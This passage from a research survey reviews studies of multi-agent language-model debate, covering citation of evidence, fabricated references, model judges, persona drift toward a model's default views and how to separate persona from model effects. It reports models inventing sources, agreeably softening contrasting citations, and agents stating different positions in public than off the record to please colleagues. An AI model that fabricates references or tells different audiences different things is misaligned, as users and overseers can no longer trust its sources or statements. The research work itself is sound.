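On average, R-Debater scored 0.45 higher than the model alone, but just adding retrieved text to the prompt produced almost nine-tenths of that gain. R-Debater's more elaborate procedure made a clear further difference to the Fact score only with Claude.

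People seem to have preferred R-Debater for reasons other than its Fact score. Twenty members of a university debating association chose R-Debater's speech 76.3 percent of the time, Agent4Debate's 15.8 percent and the unaided model's 7.9 percent. They never chose the speech from the model with retrieved text in its prompt, although that method's Fact score was about three times that of the model alone. The percentages match 29, 6 and 3 choices out of 38, so the sample was probably small.

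Retrieved evidence can lose its value when a system uses it in a speech. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a debate about young employees who challenge workplace culture, the system retrieved a case about employee feedback at Meituan, a Chinese technology company, but the rebuttal they print mentions only "many successful companies". An opponent can't look up an unnamed company, and one case doesn't support a claim about many.

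### Evidence cards

*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, a system whose evidence is easier to check. DeepDebater takes part in American policy debate, a school and college competition in which teams argue for and against a plan. Debaters in this format rely on *cards*. Each card contains a long quotation from a published source with the key passages highlighted, a full citation, and a "tag" that sums up what the quotation is supposed to show, so readers can check the tag against the quotation.

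DeepDebater uses keywords to search over 3 million cards from real tournaments. For each argument, its agents write queries, often go through hundreds of cards, choose the best and draft the argument, and a reviewing agent criticises the draft. Teams of agents build each part of the case this way. Each later team receives the whole debate up to that point, so it can attack the other side's cards.

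Five experienced debate coaches rated three arguments by the system and three by people, without knowing which were which. Faithfulness, meaning how accurately the tag summarises the card, averaged 4.81 out of 5 for the system and 4.05 for people. The system also scored higher on factuality (4.45 against 3.98) and overall quality (4.32 against 3.65). These ratings are direct evidence about whether the cards support their tags, but they cover only six arguments.

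The evidence about whole debates is weaker. Roush and colleagues simulated 20 debates in which the DeepDebater system argued against opening cases written by people. DeepDebater won 17 with Google's Gemini as the judge and 16 with Claude judging the same transcripts. The reported win rate with GPT-4.1 as the judge is 83 percent, which is impossible with 20 debates. Gemini often praised the system's evidence when explaining its decisions, but a model judge may not be able to tell good evidence from a confident reference to it.

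### Whether model judges can score evidence use

A competition for debating systems makes it possible to compare model judges with people. Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of Touché 2025*, describe the task. Each system argued against a simulated user and could draw on a collection of about 300,000 arguments. Annotators then answered four yes-or-no questions about every response:

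- *Quantity*: does it make at least one argument, and at most one attack and one defence?
- *Quality*: can it be deduced from the arguments the system retrieved?
- *Relation*: does it fit the conversation and oppose the user?
- *Manner*: is it clear and precise?

Quality is thus a test of support. It doesn't test whether the retrieved arguments are true.

*DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) reports results for six models given the same prompt, which limited responses to 60 words and required the models to rely strictly on the retrieved arguments without citing them individually. The table gives the percentage of responses that met each criterion. The baseline system repeated the best-matching claim from the collection.

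| System | Quantity | Quality | Relation | Manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35 | 100 | 32 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41 | 31 | 87 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 26 | 74 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 17 | 82 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70 | 7 | 80 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 5 | 94 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 2 | 86 | 58 |

The models usually opposed the user, but even the best model kept to its evidence less than a third of the time. Quality differed widely among models given the same instructions, which shows that the choice of underlying model can matter a lot.

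The same six models also judged the responses. In one exchange, the user cited photographs from space to argue that the Earth is not flat. GPT-4.1, which was supposed to disagree, replied that some people find photographs insufficient, but that measurements and the different stars visible from each hemisphere also show the Earth to be round. Perhaps the facts influenced its reply more than the side it was assigned. The annotators failed the response on all four criteria because it took the user's side, while all six model judges passed it on every one.

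This is a plain error on Relation, since the response doesn't oppose the user. It is less informative about evidence, because the annotators don't say in their reason whether the reply is clear or follows from the retrieved arguments.

The overall results are more useful. Miyaguchi and Johnston report each judge's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of responses the judge passed that the annotators also passed) with recall (the share of responses the annotators passed that the judge passed too):

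F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On Quality, the model judges scored between 0.21 and 0.29, below the 0.38 that a judge would score by passing every response. The annotators passed 24 percent of all responses on Quality, but only 15 to 18 percent of those that a model judge had passed. A response that a model judge had passed was therefore less likely to follow from the evidence than one picked at random. On Relation, the judges scored 0.88 to 0.90, barely above the 0.87 that a judge would score by passing everything.

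This is partly because the baseline supplied about half of all the responses that met the Quality criterion, yet the model judges scored it lower than the six models' more polished replies. The baseline's responses met the criterion because they copied a claim, and a copied claim always follows from itself.

The judges may also have lacked the information they needed. The abridged prompt that Miyaguchi and Johnston print includes the issue, the user's argument and the reply, but not the retrieved arguments, which even a person would need to judge support. The results are good evidence against trusting a judge that isn't given the sources, but they don't show how well the same models would do if they had them.

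Asking several judges doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. The two Claude judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.84, and the two GPT judges' scores 0.77. CLEF's 2026 *Touché* page lists no debating task, so there is no newer round to compare.

### References in academic writing

Two larger studies measure how models cite sources, but in academic writing rather than debate, so the models have no opponent who might catch a false reference or demand a better one.

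*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested whether the references that language models produce exist. Ten models without access to a search tool produced 69,557 references on subjects in engineering, climate science, medicine and AI. A program looked for each reference in three scholarly databases and scored the best match out of 100, with up to 60 points for title similarity and 20 each for authors and year. The table shows the percentage of references that scored below a strict threshold of 80 and a looser one of 65.

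| Model | Below 80 points | Below 65 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 11.4 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 23.3 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9 | 14.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3 | 16.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2 | 23.8 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3 | 18.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8 | 19.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4 | 18.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8 | 22.8 |

Naser counts every reference scoring below 80 points as hallucinated, which overstates how often models invent sources. In a check with web search, 71 of 75 references scoring between 65 and 79 were real. The looser column is therefore a better estimate of how many references exist, though wrong authors or a wrong year still make a source harder to find.

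However, both columns probably understate how often models fail when they cite from memory. By the strict threshold, models failed on 74.1 percent of references when asked for recent work and 55.0 percent when asked for foundational work, both well above the overall 41.7 percent. The overall rate is probably lower because some prompts gave the models a list of papers to choose from, which made it easy to name a real one.

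Naser told models not to cite in a control prompt, and they gave no references in 3,030 answers. Naser concludes from this that models fabricate references only when asked to cite, but the result shows only that the models followed the instruction.

Checking whether models cite the same titles may help catch fabricated references. Only 16.5 percent of titles cited by a single model passed the strict test, compared with 87.4 percent of those cited by two. The supplied lists may have inflated the second figure, since several models could pick the same real paper from them. In a debate, this check would work only on references the agents gave before reading one another's responses, because an agent can copy a false reference as easily as a real one.

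In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how writers use the sources they cite. They removed every sentence containing a citation from 1,746 recent papers on language processing. Six models then wrote replacements using the paper's title, the section heading and the sentences on either side, and chose which papers to cite. A model judge labelled each original and replacement as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or only mentioning it. A contrasting citation presents the work as a rival, a contrary finding or something to improve on.

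| Writer | Contrasting citations | Contrasting originals that stayed contrasting |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 35% |

The models turned 12.5 to 31.1 percent of contrasting citations into supporting ones, but at most 7.6 percent of supporting citations into contrasting ones. A second model judge found even fewer contrasting citations, and giving GPT-5.1 web search made essentially no difference.

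Liu and colleagues suggest that models' general tendency to be agreeable may partly explain the gap. The task also put the models at a disadvantage because they saw only a few sentences, while the papers' authors knew their own results and could see which earlier findings these contradicted. In a debate, an instruction to attack the other side's sources might remove the gap, though neither study tests this.

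### How far opposing evidence moves a model

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) measured how models' positions change when they read arguments on a contested issue. They took 107 issues, with human-written arguments for each side, from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. Each model had to choose a side after reading no arguments, arguments for only one side, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. Five models answered on every issue, and four others answered on the ten most divisive.

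A model's score counts only the cases where its most common answer flips. Each flip adds the change in the share of answers, multiplied by a weight. The weight is 3 for balanced arguments, 2 for a three-to-one split and 1 for arguments on one side only. Suppose a model favours a proposal 67 percent of the time on its own, but 14 percent after reading three arguments against and one for. The change is 0.53, so the flip adds 2 × 0.53 = 1.06. Dividing by the maximum of 9 and multiplying by 100 gives 11.8 points for that issue.

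On the ten divisive issues, Grok 3 scored 10.6, GPT-4o mini 9.4 and the other seven models between 5.7 and 7.8. Grok 3 mini scored lowest, so models from the same developer can differ widely. These averages are hard to interpret because they combine how often a model flips with how far it moves.

Triedman and Shmatikov found that adding a single contrary argument shifted the answers of eight of the nine models by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue. For example, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, every time after reading only arguments against it, but only 6.7 percent of the time when it also read one argument in favour.

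Qian's debating agents were far harder to persuade than the MillStone models, but they had already written a defence of their own answer. MillStone didn't have its models do this, and every prompt made them choose a side. All of MillStone's arguments also came from a reputable source, so the test doesn't show whether models give weak evidence less weight. It recorded only which side a model chose, not whether the model addressed the evidence in its reply.

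Different models tended to respond to the same arguments, especially if they came from the same family. The median correlation between two models' responses was 0.72 within a family and 0.51 across families. A mixed group may therefore judge evidence somewhat more independently than copies of one model would.

### Persona, backbone and citation

No study appears to have measured how agents cite evidence in a debate while varying both persona and underlying model. Xu and colleagues varied personality instructions and models, but measured accuracy and influence. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) runs personas on several models and examines their moral judgements and styles of persuasion.

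The closest study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), varies roles instead of personas. Models checked 300 real-world claims against fixed sets of passages, which mixed fact-checkers' notes on the claim with notes on other claims. An advocate and a challenger each proposed quotations and stated whether these supported or contradicted the claim. A program checked that the quotations were genuine. An auditor then judged what each quotation showed, without knowing what its proposer had said, and the program counted the quotation only if the auditor and proposer agreed.

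Pavlíček and colleagues swapped a smaller and a larger Qwen model between the jobs of proposing quotations and auditing them. In this setup, the choice of auditor affected the result more than the choice of models proposing the quotations. Changing the auditor changed whether the verdict was right on 19 to 20 percent of claims. Changing the proposing models did so on 8 to 10 percent, about as many as when a single model read the same passages in a different order.

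However, no arrangement was clearly more accurate than the others. They got 153 to 164 claims right, compared with 186 for the smaller model judging alone and 196 for a vote among five of its readings. The procedure scored lower mainly because it left almost half the claims undecided.

When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant notes and left only notes about other claims, the single models and the multi-role procedures still reached a verdict on 7 to 14 percent of claims. The models may have answered from memory or read too much into an unrelated passage. So a correct verdict doesn't by itself show that an agent used the evidence it was given.

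## Whether an agent keeps its persona or reverts to its model's habits

A persona is usually a few sentences of instructions, while the model has habits from all of its training. If those habits override the personas, agents with different personas may argue much like copies of one agent. Habits can override a persona in several ways. Suppose a designer tells an agent in the café debate to oppose Sunday opening throughout.

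| Failure | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Failure from the start | Its first message already supports Sunday opening. |
| Drift over turns | It opposes Sunday opening at first, but its objections fade as the conversation gets longer. |
| Yielding to facts | It stops objecting when the accounts show that Sundays would be profitable. |

In all three cases the agent ends up in favour, so its final position doesn't show which failure occurred.

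### Evidence that personas govern behaviour

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* tested personas on an unusually large scale. It combined six traits (age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality) into 500 personas and ran them on four models. The agents read 131 personal disputes from a Reddit forum and rated who was to blame, from 1 (the author of the post) to 5 (the other people involved). Human ratings of these disputes averaged 3.

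Ideology and personality had the strongest effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least and authoritarian-right personas blamed the author most, while social class made no significant difference. Pairs of agents that disagreed then debated for up to five rounds. Libertarian personas reached agreement most often, while authoritarian personas took longer and agreed less often. Libertarian-left personas appealed more to emotion, and authoritarian personas appealed more to authority.

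Personas affected both the agents' opening judgements and how they argued, but they mostly changed how much an agent blamed the author rather than whom it blamed. The model largely set the range within which a persona moved an agent's judgement. On GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, every persona group averaged below 3, as did GPT-4o without a persona, at 2.86. Only Qwen3 lacked this consistent lean.

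Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, reports that personas also give agents stable psychological profiles. Two agents on a small Llama model, an "evidence-driven analyst" and a "values-focused ethicist", debated 362 topics from Reddit's Change My View forum. The analyst consistently reported more mental effort than the ethicist in both three-round and seven-round debates, while the two reported almost the same confidence.

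The agents' self-ratings are weak evidence, because an agent told to be an analyst may report more effort without reasoning any differently. The agents' final statements had an average similarity of 0.88 after three rounds and 0.89 after seven, where 1 means identical. This suggests that agents can describe themselves differently and still make similar arguments, though it doesn't prove that they agreed.

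Reza also had two contrarian agents debate, and they converged less. But these agents ran on a different model, gpt-oss-20B, so the change in model or persona could explain the difference. When Reza replaced their neutral moderator with one instructed to build consensus, they agreed more, although their self-reported confidence and effort stayed the same.

### Drift toward the model's default view

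Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence that a model's own leanings affect what agents argue despite their personas, in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They created 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents with detailed backgrounds and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, mainly on a version of GPT-3.5. To find the model's own leaning, they added a "default" agent whose only instruction was "You are an American". The agents regularly rated how serious each problem was from 0 to 10, and the software kept these ratings out of the conversation.

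The default agent's ratings barely changed, while the partisan agents' ratings moved toward the default agent's, mostly in the first round. On every topic except immigration, the default agent leaned toward the Democratic side, so the Republican agents moved much further than the Democratic agents.

Two further tests make it unlikely that the default agent was persuading the others or that the two sides were compromising. The partisans drifted in the same direction when the default agent took no part, and Republican agents became more moderate even when they talked only to other Republicans. People seem to do the opposite. In an English study that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite, discussion among supporters of the same party made their views more polarised.

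The most direct test retrained the model and kept the personas the same. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked a Republican agent running on Mistral 7B a set of 100 political questions, collected 20 answers to each, and trained the model on those 2,000 answers. The default agent's final rating of racism then fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how many of the model's parameters the training could change. Agents that debated on the retrained model with their original personas also shifted their ratings in the Republican direction. All of these models are now old, but the method gives good evidence of cause and effect for the models it was used on.

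*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) reports similar drift in later models. Republican agents moved toward the neutral agent over ten rounds, while Democratic and neutral agents mostly stayed where they were. The researchers had interviewed the agents before the debates to check their personas. When given detailed personas, Republican agents gave answers that fitted their personas 89 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the persona's gender. An agent can therefore pass an interview about its persona and still drift in a debate.

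Some models kept to their personas better than others. DeepSeek-R1's agents took similar political positions whatever their party, and Gemma 7B's "neutral" agent often took a side.

Bandaru and colleagues also ran debates that mixed models. The neutral agent didn't favour whichever partisan shared its model. On gun violence, for example, its attitude was about the same when it shared GPT-4o mini with the Democrat as when it shared Llama 3.2 with the Republican. So drift toward a model's default view doesn't seem to depend on agents recognising and following others that run on the same model.

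One result limits the claim that agents always move toward the model's default. Consistent with what Taubenfeld and colleagues had found, two agents from the same party didn't become more extreme when they debated alone. When a neutral agent joined them, they became more extreme on some topics (immigration for Republicans, gun violence and abortion for Democrats). The mix of agents in a debate can therefore outweigh the model's leaning. This exception needs to be replicated, because the evidence is ten debates per topic on one small Llama model, with Mistral 7B scoring the attitudes.

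### Personas that slip during a conversation

A persona can also slip without the agent moving toward any particular view. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, gave GPT-3.5 agents national personas and had groups of five discuss questions about international relations. Each agent answered privately before and after the discussion. The researchers left out agents whose first answers didn't fit surveys of their assigned country, which removed many failures from the start. They still found three problems:

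- *Conformity*: an agent goes along with the others in the discussion and returns to its own opinion in private. Agents that began a debate as the only dissenter gave the same private answer before and after it 46.5 percent of the time. Those agents had voiced a different opinion during the debate about 43 percent of the time.
- *Confabulation*: an agent's final private answer is one that it hadn't given before and that nobody had proposed in the discussion.
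- *Impersonation*: an agent speaks as a member of a nationality that isn't its own, often one that the previous message had mentioned.

The opening speaker sometimes changed its opinion before anyone else had spoken. It had learned only which nationalities were in the group, so no argument or fact from the debate can explain the change.

Baltaji and colleagues report that confabulation and impersonation were more common in debates, where agents were told to stand firm, than in collaborative discussions. Confabulation affected 15.6 percent of final answers after debates and 8.9 percent after collaboration, while impersonation affected 3.1 percent of messages in debates and 0.3 percent in collaboration. Another version of the study, *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (2024), reports far lower rates, and both problems were less common in debates. Confabulation was 1.1 percent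 in debates and 1.6 percent in collaboration, and impersonation was 0.018 percent and about 0.5 percent. Together, the two versions show that both problems occurred, but they don't establish how often or whether telling agents to stand firm makes the problems more or less common.

*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models drifted more than smaller ones. Pairs of agents discussed 36 personal themes, such as friendship and regret, and filled in psychological questionnaires after every twelve themes. Without personas, Llama 3.1 8B showed no significant change on 23 of 40 measures, compared with only 6 for the 70-billion-parameter version and 7 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

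The small models were stable partly because they often replied that they were AI systems without a personal life. The larger models invented memories and feelings, which may have influenced their later answers. Their drift may therefore be a side effect of engaging more fully in the conversation.

Personas didn't reliably prevent drift. GPT-4o was stable on 5 measures without a persona, 2 with a persona that was hard to influence, and 6 with one that was easy to influence. For Llama 405B, the counts were 7, 16 and 10. Llama's increase may partly be an artefact of sample size. The researchers counted a measure as stable if they found no significant change, and they ran 20 conversations without a persona but only 10 for each type of persona, which made real changes harder to detect when agents had personas.

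### An adversary that votes for everything

Some agents never adopt their persona. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had six models draft constitutions for an imagined community of AI agents. In each of the 40 sessions, one model played all the personas, including an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian. Half of the sessions also included the "Hegemon", an authoritarian antagonist. The agents wrote proposals independently, commented on them, made final arguments and voted on every provision of the resulting draft.

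The Hegemon voted against 94 percent of provisions when it ran on GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, but for every provision on Mistral Small and on Elephant Alpha, whose developer is undisclosed. On those last two models, even its opening proposals were indistinguishable from those of cooperative agents. It wrote them before reading anything from the other agents, so social pressure can't have made it drop the persona.

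The finding covers only four sessions with Mistral and two with Elephant, but other votes fit the same pattern. When run on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the libertarian voted against 37 percent of provisions, compared with 3 percent on Mistral and none on Elephant. Mistral and Elephant may approve most drafts, whatever persona they are playing.

Keeping a persona doesn't guarantee influence. The constitutions covered much the same mix of themes with or without the Hegemon, even on models where it dissented, because its one vote out of six couldn't defeat a provision.

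### Advocates that yield to facts

In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) tested what happens when a role conflicts with evidence. The experiments used a system that rates political statements with the help of three advocates, one critical, one balanced and one charitable. Each advocate receives a fact-checking report, scores the statement and explains its reasoning. The charitable advocate looks for good intentions and supporting evidence.

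Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large each played the charitable advocate on 30 English statements, five times per statement. Mistral Large then classified each explanation as charitable, balanced or critical. The counts for Claude are derived from the measures Dietrich reports.

| Advocate | Charitable | Balanced | Critical | Role fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 96 | 33 | 15 | 67% |
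| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 35 | 57 | 39% |

Role fidelity counts a balanced explanation and a critical one as equally bad. Dietrich adds four measures that distinguish them, based on a scale where critical is −1, balanced is 0 and charitable is +1:

- *Expected drift distance* is the average distance between the assigned role and the classified one. For Mistral it is (33 × 1 + 15 × 2) / 144, or 0.44. For Claude it is 0.99.
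- The *directional drift index* keeps the sign, so it is −0.44 for Mistral. A charitable advocate can drift only one way, so the sign matters mainly for the balanced role, where drift in both directions can cancel out.
- The *role drift index* looks only at the charitable advocate's failures. It is 0.5 if they are all balanced and 1 if they are all critical. Mistral's is 0.66 and Claude's 0.81.
- *Entropy-based role stability* is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of explanations in each category. It is 0 if all the explanations fall into one category and about 1.1 if they are spread evenly. An agent that always plays the wrong role also scores 0, so this measures consistency and not fidelity.

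Dietrich says that when Mistral failed, it abandoned the role without switching to the opposite side. But 15 of Mistral's explanations were critical, so the difference is one of degree.

Fidelity depended heavily on the factual score the advocate gave the statement:

| Advocate's factual score | Claude in role | Mistral in role |
|---|---|---|
| −1: distorted | 0 of 71 | 31% of 32 |
| 0: opinion or unverifiable | 18 of 35 | 58% of 55 |
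| +1 or +2: plausible or verified | 44 of 44 | 95% of 57 |

Claude abandoned the charitable role in all 71 cases that it scored as distorted. (Elsewhere Dietrich counts 75 such cases, and Claude stayed in role in none of them.) Dietrich concludes that contrary facts set a limit beyond which an advocate can't remain charitable.

The result is less clear-cut than it looks because the advocate supplied the factual score itself, in the same response as its explanation. A model that writes a critical explanation will tend to give a low score to match. Someone other than the advocate would have to rate the statements to show that the facts caused the change.

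The scores also affect the comparison between models, since Claude judged more than twice as many cases to be distorted as Mistral did. If Mistral had given each score as often as Claude did, while keeping its own fidelity at each score, it would have stayed in role about 56 percent of the time instead of 67, narrowing the 28-point gap between them by 11 points. But the advocate was prompted to lean toward higher scores, so giving high scores may itself be part of playing the role well.

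A second problem is that Mistral Large was also the classifier. Dietrich chose it because it wasn't an advocate in the original system, but in this comparison it classified its own writing as well as Claude's. It might label charitable arguments correctly more often when they are in its own style. Dietrich compared its labels with the assigned roles, not with human labels, so a classifier error counts as a failure by the advocate. Mistral led by 15 to 36 points in all four combinations of two languages and two fact-checking models, but the classifier was the same in all four.

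The critical advocate had the opposite difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed critical in all 22 cases with the lowest factual score and in 78 percent of the 72 that it scored as distorted (−1), but in none of the 56 cases with higher scores. Dietrich infers that facts constrain a charitable advocate more tightly than a critic, because the critic sometimes stays in role on distorted statements. But distorted statements are easy to criticize. Plausible or verified statements are harder, and the critic failed to stay in role on all 54 of those, so the two roles look more alike than Dietrich suggests.

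Mistral Large kept a charitable role better than Claude did, while Mistral Small never kept an adversarial one. The models and tasks differ, but a shared tendency to agree could explain both results. If so, a high fidelity score in one role is weak evidence of how a model will do in another.

### Traces of the model in an agent's style

Even an agent that stays in role can show signs of its underlying model. In Dietrich's system, GPT-5.2 kept repeating the phrase "not verifiable as stated", and Gemini models sometimes described themselves as trained by Google. Removing model names from messages wouldn't remove either clue.

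The classifier recognised the balanced advocate 89 percent of the time, which Dietrich takes as evidence of such a fingerprint. But the classifier had to identify the role, not the model, and GPT-5.2 was the only model in that role. The result therefore doesn't show that another agent could tell which model it was reading.

The subjects an agent chooses can also be a clue to its underlying model. In Ricaud and Galushko's sessions, GLM-4.5-Air devoted 50 percent of its clauses to freedom of thought and expression for AI agents, compared with 12 percent for gpt-oss-120b. Having another model rewrite every message could hide an agent's favourite phrases, but its favourite subjects would remain. The rewriting could also change how persuasive an argument is, as Zhao and colleagues found when one model restated another's argument.

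### When leaving a role is a fault

If the goal is a correct answer, the persona is only a means to it. An agent told to defend an answer of 100 euros for the coat should abandon it when it sees that the correct answer is 96. Sticking to 100 would count as high role fidelity but make the group less accurate.

A debate before a judge is different because the judge relies on hearing both sides. If the critic starts to agree, the judge no longer hears the opposing case. In Dietrich's system, a charitable advocate that writes a critical assessment also gives the critical view extra weight. But an advocate that invents evidence to stay in role may mislead the judge more than one that concedes.

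An agent can sometimes concede a fact and stay in its role. One of Dietrich's statements is that electric vehicles are already carbon-neutral over their full life cycle. A charitable advocate could concede that this is false and add that lower emissions are still a good reason to prefer them. The classifier assigns such a reply only one category, so an advocate whose reply is labeled "critical" may still have found something of value in the statement.

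In a simulation, drift toward the model's default view is a fault even if that view is correct, because the agents are supposed to change their minds only as real people would.

Failing to adopt a persona from the start is harder to excuse than losing it later. A designer adds an adversary to get objections, and an adversary that approves everything can make a proposal look as if it has survived criticism.

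### Keeping an agent in character

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of remedies for drift. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD who told a friend about their school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four model judges rated how strongly the student showed each of 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54.

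The researchers compared three kinds of help: a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona, the full persona text again, and a short instruction written by a separate model. That model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and based the instruction on the symptoms that had changed. The last column shows how much each kind slowed the decline once it could take effect.

| Help | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
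|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | 26.6–26.9 | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| Full persona again | 26.2–26.3 | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| Instruction about specific symptoms | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every kind of help slowed the drift without stopping it. Giving reminders or repeating the persona only after ratings had fallen worked no better, on average, than doing so on a fixed schedule. The benefit faded quickly. When the software repeated the full persona on a fixed schedule, ratings rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals with a repetition and fell by an average of 5.2 points over intervals without one, though the second figure includes the early decline before any help began.

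The 87 percent figure probably overstates how well the specific instructions preserved the whole character. The model that wrote those instructions worked from the same symptom ratings that the researchers used to measure success. A student could score well by displaying the listed symptoms even if other parts of its personality changed.

Leins and colleagues didn't test debates, where opponents challenge what an agent says. The agents in Taubenfeld and colleagues' debates received their background story on every turn and still drifted, so repetition alone may not be enough. However, their story came before the whole conversation, while Leins and colleagues inserted the persona as a new message before the next reply. Moving the persona closer to the reply would be easy to test.

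Training the model is another option, but it takes more resources. Leins and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning reduced persona inconsistency by more than 55 percent. Taubenfeld and colleagues' retraining made agents hold a viewpoint more consistently, but the heaviest version cut Mistral 7B's score on a set of exam questions from 59.0 to 48.6 percent. Retraining also changed the model for every persona, so a debate between two firm partisans might need two differently trained models.

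Reminders are designed to counter drift and may do little for the other failures. If an adversary cooperates in its first message, it needs a different prompt or model. A designer can catch this by reading the opening proposals before the debate begins. If an advocate yields to facts, a stronger instruction to stay in role could encourage it to defend a falsehood. Dietrich instead asked the charitable advocate to look for a valid core or an understandable intention in a false statement. This raised Claude's fidelity from about 0 to 51 percent on statements it scored as opinion or unverifiable, but made no difference on those it scored as distorted.

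## How to separate the effect of a persona from the effect of a model

Suppose a sceptic running on model A makes 6 rebuttals in a debate, and a mediator running on model B makes 2. The difference of 4 could come from the personas, the models or both. To find out, an experimenter also has to run the sceptic on B and the mediator on A. The table shows three hypothetical results of those extra runs.

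| Case | Sceptic on A | Sceptic on B | Mediator on A | Mediator on B | Persona effect | Model effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The persona effect is the sceptic's average minus the mediator's, and the model effect is model A's average minus model B's. In case 1, the persona effect is 5.5 − 2.5 = 3 and the model effect is 4.5 − 3.5 = 1. In case 2, the persona effect is 1 and the model effect is 3, although the original pair of results is the same.

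In case 3 the persona and the model each have an average effect of 2 rebuttals, but no two agents differ by 2. On model A the sceptic makes 4 more rebuttals than the mediator, and on model B they make the same number. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, which means that the effect of the persona depends on the model.

Only a crossed design, which runs every persona on every model, can tell the three cases apart. Adding just one of the missing combinations isn't enough. In case 3, an experimenter who adds only the mediator on A will find a difference of 4 rebuttals between personas and none between models. But the sceptic makes 2 rebuttals on B, not the 6 that the experimenter would predict from those results.

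In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) put thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week and concluded that personality instructions shaped behaviour more than the choice of model did. The rate of phrases such as "I disagree" or "but" ranged from 3 to 33 per 100 sentences across personas, and from 11 to 20 across models. But every persona ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and every other model had the default persona, so the results can't show whether the "Contrarian", which used these phrases most, would have been as contrary on Claude. The agents on other models also received a slightly different instruction from the Gemini agent they were compared with.

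### Splitting an outcome into parts

For a crossed design, the number of rebuttals an agent makes can be written as a sum:

outcome = average + persona + model + interaction + partners + run + noise

- *Average* is the mean over all agents and debates. It is 4 in case 1.
- *Persona* is how far agents with this persona lie above or below the average, taking all models together. It is +1.5 for the sceptic in case 1 and −1.5 for the mediator.
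- *Model* is the same for the model, taking all personas together: +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.
- *Interaction* is what a particular pairing adds beyond these. In case 3 the average is 3, and the sceptic and model A each add 1, which predicts 5 rebuttals. The actual count is 6, so the interaction is +1.
- *Partners* is the effect of the other agents in the debate. An opponent who makes wild claims will attract more rebuttals.
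- *Run* is whatever raises or lowers the outcome for everyone in one debate, such as an unusually heated opening.
- *Noise* is the variation that remains when the same agents repeat the same debate.

Experimenters can easily confuse the effect of an agent's model with the effect of its partner. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) had ten models each play the same pairs of colleagues, and compared the position an agent took in public with the one it gave off the record. When past dealings gave an agent a reason to please its colleague, the two positions differed on 9 percent of turns for Claude Opus 4.6 and 92 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without that added history, they never differed for either model. But both colleagues in a debate always ran on the same model, so changing the agent's model also changed its partner's. Gemini's agents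 may have given in more readily, or they may have faced more insistent colleagues.

A *variance share* says how much of the differences in an outcome one part accounts for. In case 1 the four counts differ from their average by 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the squares of these add up to 10. The persona term contributes 4 × 1.5² = 9 and the model term 4 × 0.5² = 1, so their shares are 90 and 10 percent. In case 3, persona, model and interaction get a third each. More generally, the share is

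R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A model's share can change even when the size of its effect doesn't. Suppose the mediator in case 1 is replaced with a second, milder sceptic that makes 5 rebuttals on A and 4 on B. The model still makes a difference of 1 rebuttal, but its share rises from 10 to 50 percent because the personas are now more alike.

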